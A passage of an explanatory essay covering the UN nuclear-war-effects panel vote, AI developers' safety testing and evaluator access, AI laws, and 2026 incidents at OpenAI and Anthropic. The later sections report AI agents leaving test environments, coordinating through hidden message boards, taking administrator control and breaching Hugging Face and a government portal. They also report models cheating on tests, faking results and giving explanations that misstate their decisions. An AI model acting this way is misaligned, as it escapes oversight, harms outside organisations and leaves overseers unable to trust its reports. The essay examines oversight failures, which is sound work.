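These gaps leave a wide range of possible death tolls. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement of a lecture by Toon, puts possible deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions. Deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could be ten times higher, but are hard to predict.

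### The vote on a scientific panel

In October 2024, Ireland and New Zealand proposed that the UN set up a panel of 21 experts to study the effects of nuclear war. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the plan on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024). China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour.

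| Nuclear-armed state | Committee vote | Assembly vote |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes |
| France, Russia, United Kingdom | No | No |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Abstained | Did not vote |

Britain's ambassador, David Riley, said in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that the world had long known the facts and that the panel could not produce "new" evidence. He also called its objectives ill-defined and hoped voluntary contributions would cover the cost. The sponsors had already narrowed the panel's task to the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on behalf of Ireland and New Zealand*. Russia appears to have offered no explanation of its vote in the committee, since Reaching Critical Will's *Draft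 Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* lists statements by six nuclear-armed states but none by Russia.

A government can vote against a study without rejecting what it will probably find. Riley accepted that nuclear war could be devastating. A government may also oppose a study because it expects campaigners to use the results, as Robock hoped to do in support of the ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has signed. A vote in favour doesn't prove that a government wants to know the results. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks China's vote helped it look more responsible than its rivals and may ease pressure on it to explain its growing arsenal.

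Riley's claim that the panel could find nothing new is harder to defend. The National Academies had identified serious gaps in 2023, before the vote. A government can know that a nuclear war would be devastating without knowing how many warheads would cause famine in countries that took no part. Colley had made the same mistake when he treated the size of fire damage as unimportant because everyone knew that fire made things worse.

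France and the United Kingdom reportedly also tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. Trying to stop the study goes further than declining to support it, but it does not show that they feared the findings. The United States is even harder to judge as a single body, because its diplomats abstained on the UN study while a study ordered by Congress was under way.

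The UN secretary-general appointed the panel's members in July 2025, and the final report is due in 2027. The panel's mandate includes the effects of radiation, which the National Academies had to leave out.

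## What AI developers test, what they leave untested and what the law requires

Nuclear-armed governments could vote against a study of their weapons, but scientists elsewhere could still model the smoke from a nuclear war. Outsiders can do much less with an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its maker has not released. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, chooses the tests, decides who else may test the model, and writes up the results. It also pays for any delay or extra safeguards if a test finds a problem.

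### From test to system card

Developers train a large AI model on enormous amounts of data and then have to find out what it can do, because they don't program in abilities such as finding security flaws or planning laboratory work. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capability, for instance in hacking or biology, while others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for.

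To interpret a test result, developers need to decide what result would be too dangerous. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a safety framework, a published policy that also describes what the company will do if a model crosses one. The company might train the model to refuse certain requests, protect it better against theft or postpone its release. When the company releases the model, it describes the tests and the remaining risks in a system card. Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research may also test the model, usually with access that the developer grants.

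A reassuring test result can come from a harmless model or a poor test. When a system card reports that a model failed to break into a practice network, readers usually can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or badly written instructions.

### When the weak test is the cheap one

Manufacturers that must disclose bad results have a reason not to test, and AI developers have a similar reason if a bad result triggers costly safeguards. But the incentive depends on what the safety framework requires when nobody is sure whether a model has a dangerous capability. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that a new model has such a capability, and the safeguards would cost the company 100. The company can choose between two tests, neither of which gives false alarms. A thorough test costs 5 and finds the capability 90% of the time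 if it is there, while a light test costs 1 and finds it 30% of the time.

| Expected cost to the company | Safeguards only if a test finds the capability | Safeguards unless a thorough test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough test | 23 | 23 |
| Light test | 7 | 101 |
| No test | 0 | 100 |

If the company has to act only when a test finds a danger, it saves money by testing badly and saves the most by not testing at all. Thorough testing becomes by far the cheapest choice if the company must act unless a thorough test finds no danger.

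Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed something like the stricter rule in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, although it had not established that the model could do so. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its own GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber, the highest level in its framework. Developers can benefit from publishing an alarming rating because it can advertise a model's power, but these cases still suggest that they sometimes look for bad news and disclose it.

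A weakness of the stricter rule is that the developer decides what counts as ruling out a danger and can rewrite the rule. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and that the new document was a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reason to revise a threshold that proved vague, but being able to revise thresholds also gives it another way to avoid crossing them.

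Dropping the pledge also changed Anthropic's incentives, which critics of the decision tend to overlook. A company that has promised to pause would lose a great deal from an adverse finding, so it has a strong motive not to make one. Without the promise, Anthropic has less reason to avoid looking, but the public also benefits less from what it finds.

### How thin testing distorts the estimate

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) works out how limited testing affects estimates of an AI model's danger. It places every dangerous capability on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. Testers estimate how dangerous a model is from the most dangerous thing they have seen it do. That estimate is a lower bound, because the model may be capable of something worse that the tests missed.

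The model's central quantity is the detection rate, r, which measures how well the tests cover each part of the scale. If the true danger is y, the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some level x is

exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du).

The integral adds up the testing between x and y. The more testing in that range, the less likely the testers are to miss everything in it. If r is constant, the formula simplifies to exp(−r(y − x)), and the estimate soon settles at an average of about 1/r below the true value.

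Bova and colleagues set the threshold for concern at a danger level of 5 and compare two detection rates, one four times the other. Their results match rates of 2 and 0.5. They then suppose that testing nearly stops at level 6, where the detection rate falls to 0.1, perhaps because nobody had the resources to design harder tests. The table applies their formula to a model whose true danger level has reached 10.

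| Testing | Chance that testers have missed the crossing at 5 | Average underestimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Moderate throughout | 8% | 2.0 |
| Strong up to 6, then thin | 9% | 3.6 |
| Moderate up to 6, then thin | 41% | 4.6 |

In the last row, testers would on average rate a model at 5.4 when its true level was 10. Thin testing also delays detection. If danger rises by one unit with each new model, testers detect that it has crossed the threshold after half a step on average with strong testing throughout, and after one and a half steps with moderate testing. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, they have a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

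The numbers are illustrative, and real dangers don't fall on a single scale. Bova and colleagues also assume that tests never give false alarms, so in their model poor testing can only make an AI system look safer than it is. Real tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. But the result explains how a company could mislead the public with a truthful system card. It could test easy and moderate tasks thoroughly, test severe ones lightly, and report that it had found nothing severe.

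Better tests don't help if people discount the results. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing, in which staff dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. They think this is common when a deadline is close. New tests designed to support the dismissal can then further lower the estimate of the danger.

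### Late cards and short windows

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published its first report on the model's safety about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card (a safety report), saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a safety document for it in late August. Publishing a safety report late does not show that a company skipped its tests, but it does mean that the public used the model for weeks before anyone outside the company could check what it had tested for.

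Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they run out of queries before they can finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report or insists on two more weeks of testing may not get access to the next model.

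Many gaps in testing have innocent causes. The evaluation company EquiStamp would need to buy details of undisclosed security flaws to build a harder hacking test. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Models now score so highly on many older tests that the scores no longer separate a strong model from a dangerous one. Models also increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested.

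The science of testing AI is also young. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less reliable each time the scope widens, from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together. "It's a mess," she said. Immature science excuses a test that missed something, but it is a weaker excuse for a short test, because evaluators need more time to repeat and vary tests that are unreliable.

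Most outside testing takes place before a public release, but companies use their models internally long before that. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that release was no longer the important barrier, because a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable one estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's risk report describes a review before internal deployment, but the company conducted that review itself.

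Companies have also published findings that embarrassed them. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for misuse. The company revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for that period. In August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the faults they found. Anthropic found worrying behaviour around misuse in two OpenAI models, and OpenAI found that Claude did less well at resisting attempts to get round its safeguards. Rivals have little reason to test each other gently, but the exercise did not cover OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, which was not yet available.

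### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The best-documented dispute over a threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. If models help to build better models, their successors may arrive faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic therefore set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Crossing the threshold before these measures are in place would be expensive and awkward.

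In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how employees used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one employee's missing answer as a "no", which may have been a simple slip but made the result slightly more reassuring. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but METR's own tests of the model supported the conclusion.

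The August report covered newer models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

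METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the line. On the same day METR published a larger study of the company's progress up to October, and Mowshowitz quotes its main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

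Anthropic was not willfully ignorant here. It measured the speed-up, gave METR about eleven weeks with its data and staff, and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. The estimate ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so honest people could disagree about whether the figure was above two. The difference between the two versions of the August report does deserve criticism. If Brinsa describes them correctly, the public version gave a firmer answer than the internal one on the one question that decided whether the company's warning line had been crossed. Space and confidentiality can explain a missing number, but admitting that the factor might exceed two would have revealed nothing useful to a competitor.

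Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion very well either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but the public version omits most of the reasoning behind that figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He replied that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The safety and commercial reasons call for the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and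 promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

### Do the models look before they act?

As developers hand more research to AI models, a danger may go unnoticed because a model didn't check for it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether four models from OpenAI and Anthropic would inspect safety evidence when doing so was optional. In each scenario, the model plays a professional about to launch a system in healthcare, fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. It can inspect the evidence or launch immediately. If it inspects, it learns of a problem and decides whether to halt, proceed or fix part of the problem.

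A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and a halt earns nothing. Tafveez varied the probability of a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), its severity, how the scenario presented the evidence and the penalty for looking at it, which gave 900 combinations. Tafveez tested each model five times on each combination. The first column of figures below covers the scenarios that offered a named report directly. The other columns come from a follow-up on 50 scenarios, some chosen because models had often skipped the evidence.

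| Model | Inspected overall | Free to look | Free, but looking creates a duty to fix problems and may delay or cancel the launch | Looking costs 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 100% | 40% | 18% |

Many people in the dictator games declined free information that might have obliged them to be generous, but these models always looked when looking was free and had no consequences. To find out which consequence reduced inspection, Tafveez removed the threat that the launch would be cancelled but kept the duty to fix any problem. Inspection rose from 40% to 86% for o3 and from 90% to 96% for Sonnet 4.6, so the threat to the launch had reduced inspection more than the duty had. When looking meant losing 60 points, adding a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8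 more likely to look, perhaps because it made the check seem like part of the procedure.

The models explained nearly all their decisions as a weighing of expected gains and losses, but they didn't weigh them well. Suppose that every problem would make an unchecked launch fail, and that a model that finds one halts. Inspecting then saves 150 points whenever there is a problem, so it is worth 150 × 0.1 = 15 points when the probability of a problem is 10% and 150 × 0.7 = 105 points when it is 70%. A model that did this calculation would spend 30 points on inspection only in the second case. In the experiment, raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points for any model. The severity of the problem had a much larger effect. For o3, inspection rose from 15% when problems were negligible to 89% when they were severe.

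Their explanations could mislead a supervisor. In another test, Tafveez took cases in which Sonnet 4.6 had skipped the evidence and raised the stated probability of a problem to 70%. The model mentioned the change in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Between 48% and 80% of selected decisions changed when scattered records were presented as a report the model could search for, but the models often left this out of their reasons.

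None of the models' explanations for skipping showed a wish to stay ignorant. That is weak evidence, as Tafveez concedes, because a model's stated reasons may omit what influenced its choice, and the coding rules favoured the label "expected value" wherever an explanation compared gains and losses. The scenarios were also artificial. Each stated that evidence existed and what it would cost, while a model doing real research would have to notice that something was missing. Still, cost had a large and consistent effect on skipping. A developer that gives its models a tight budget and rewards them for finishing may get fewer safety checks even if no person or model wanted to avoid the answer.

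### Must a developer look?

American chemical law long required companies to report evidence of a serious hazard without requiring them to look for one. Newer AI laws narrow that gap to varying degrees.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, whether and how it uses third parties, and how it manages the risk from using models internally. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent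 risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 thus requires a developer to test for catastrophic risk only as thoroughly as it has promised to. The invented company thought there was a 5% chance that its model could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, and declined a six-week test. It broke California law if it had promised that test in its framework, but may not have if it had promised only a quick screening. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The company's managers could sincerely say that they knew of no catastrophic capability, and a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to say so without the test.

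New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it too relies on a framework that the developer writes. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Neither law requires an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but California's governor vetoed it in 2024.

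Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

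| | In force | Must the developer test? | Outside evaluators | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | As far as its own framework promises | Must disclose how far it used them | Protects staff responsible for critical safety risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As far as its own framework promises | No audit required | Left to general employment law |
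| EU, AI Act | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Yes, by state-of-the-art methods | Expected by the code, with exceptions | Covered by the EU's general whistleblower rules |

The invented company would probably have broken European law by skipping the test. But "state of the art" is a modest standard when the best tests are poor, and a company could run every recognised test, miss the capability and still comply in full. The Act is also aimed at models that a company puts on the European market, and it constrains models kept inside the company much less. California does require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state, although the developers' own frameworks determine what those assessments involve.

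### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, after AI agents had repeatedly broken into outside companies' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. The evaluators would have access like an employee's, so they could follow a model through its training instead of seeing it for a few days before release. OpenAI soon agreed, and other large developers signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

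Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Both companies were worried that an evaluator might carry secrets to a competitor. The concern is fair, but a source with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk.

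A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work under the new arrangement. The six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk staff (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). They can publish without approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may describe what was removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

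The terms for other evaluators vary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and so far only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish freely and get more information than those at the lowest level, who need Anthropic's permission to publish. The lowest level includes the biosafety group SecureBio. METR had recently worked under those terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Even an unused veto can make evaluators more cautious, although METR's criticism of the February report suggests that its staff were not easily intimidated.

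McCandlish described the heavily redacted study METR published in November as separate from the embedded programme, so its redactions do not show how the new terms will work, though they do reveal a problem the terms will face. What makes Anthropic's research faster is among the most important facts for judging the danger, but Anthropic may still remove some of this information because it concerns how the company builds its models.

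Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but developers have given it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The consulting company Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is further from meeting that standard. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do this work.

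Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. A bank can't remove its inspectors, but an AI developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can refuse to renew the arrangement. Evaluators with the most access therefore have the same reason to stay on good terms with the company as the testers Chan described, who had a rate-limited connection. The new access is still a large improvement. Evaluators who see internal estimates can notice when a public report sounds more certain than the private one, which is how the disagreement over the factor of two became known.

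Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with third-party evaluators (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The reason for the dismissals is not clear from the public record. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients.

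## What AI companies knew about their agents' intrusions in 2026

A developer can find out how well a model hacks only by letting it try. In 2026 several models got out of their test and training environments and into other people's computers. They were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe incident his company had seen. Earlier incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came to light over the next two months.

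| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI's agents on an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | The Australian government in September |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Spring | Some weeks before 4 September | The public on 4 September, from Reuters |
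| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | Late July | The public on 30 July |
| Google's incident | May | By September | The public in September, after a press report |

### Eight weeks of signals

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to behaviour that began in May. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission and were leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI's research network. An internal team noticed both at about that time. OpenAI has not explained why the executives responsible for security did not hear about it.

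On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skill and found the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents overloaded the service they were using, and it went down. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, fixed the flaw by the next day and reported it to the software's maker.

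The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

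Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected agents at work inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face users' credentials, and they told Hugging Face on 20 July. The public heard on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) published a statement headed "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline did not indicate that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face.

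OpenAI told Hugging Face about the breach within a day of discovering it, but the discovery came 55 days after the sightings in late May and 23 days after the alarm on 27 June. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", adding that it had the benefit of hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Hindsight is a fair defence for May, when a few agents had left odd notes, but a weaker one for 27 June, because by then the staff on call had the message board in front of them.

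### What made the companies search

Anthropic began a review because of the attack on Hugging Face. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet from misconfigured test environments and entered real systems without permission, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic published the findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so it could presumably have found the April case in May had it looked. Most likely, the company assumed its test environments were closed and did not check.

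OpenAI was less forthcoming about the German website, which its agents had turned into another message board that spring. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). According to the Reuters story, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted at length on his blog, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept the matter quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into more such incidents, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted.

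News of the Australian breach took longest to reach the people affected. In June OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare statistics site run by Services Australia, which delivers the country's health and welfare payments, and opened files that were not public. The company notified the agency 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach at first. Because the breach happened in June, the notice went out by 22 September at the latest. If OpenAI learned of the breach in August, it therefore waited at most 52 days to tell the agency, which is still a long time to leave a government unaware that someone has read its files. Australians heard about the breach from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

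On 16 September OpenAI described six cases of model misbehaviour, such as covering up mistakes or inventing data, and said it would investigate and report such behaviour from then on, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). On 25 September it said that its agents had interacted with American government websites in ways nobody had anticipated, though it did not consider this a breach. It also admitted that images from 53 ChatGPT conversations or uploads had ended up on image-hosting sites. In October Anthropic reported further incidents, which it said had limited impact and did not involve customer data or internal systems (the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026)).

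### Two e-mails and a resignation

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees e-mailed senior executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages and published its account on 29 September, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures.

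The same article, The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that outside researchers had recently found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. According to the article's summary of its reply, OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. That may answer the outside researchers, but it does not explain what the executives told their own staff.

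The e-mails are unusual among the warnings in this history because the two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not watching closely enough to notice a danger if there was one, whereas Thiokol's engineers warned NASA about a particular danger, cold rubber. An executive who turns down a warning like the employees' cannot later say that nobody told him the monitoring was inadequate, even if nobody could have told him which danger it would miss.

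In October, David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He had spent more than three years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. Robinson called incidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Financial Express. He objected above all to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake would not cause a disaster.

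OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training when it needed to. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for change but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. He complained of haste and "unimpeded optimism". Having edited a dozen safety reports, he was well placed to notice if colleagues were suppressing results, but he doesn't accuse them of this in the published excerpts.

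By then, Axios had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). A second *Scoop* (Mills 2026), published on 24 November, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Employees of more than one company said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and those who knew the models best feared their leaders would put profits first.

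OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

These executives probably knew about the danger in general. Altman had just praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making models do what people intend, had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. But a chief executive can talk publicly about the end of the world and still not hear that agents in one of his company's tests have gotten onto the internet. In early July, the people running OpenAI's incident response had not heard about the message board either.

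### An outside investigation with fixed dates

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

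OpenAI chose the period that METR reviewed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed dates began on 26 June, but that virtually everything it read was from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's investigation process. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for most of the dates when its staff noticed something, and for the date when they decided not to stop the test.

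In other respects OpenAI was open. It had planned for METR's researchers to spend two days on its premises, but it invited them back twice, partly to supply data they had said was missing. They ended up with six days there and over a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so. OpenAI also gave METR free use of its models for the work, worth about $400,000. METR admitted that it had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

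METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the right to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

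### Pauses, and a model held back

Much of what OpenAI did after 20 July suggests that it was willing to learn about its models' behaviour. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models. It also published its finding that it had unintentionally rewarded some of the same behaviour during training.

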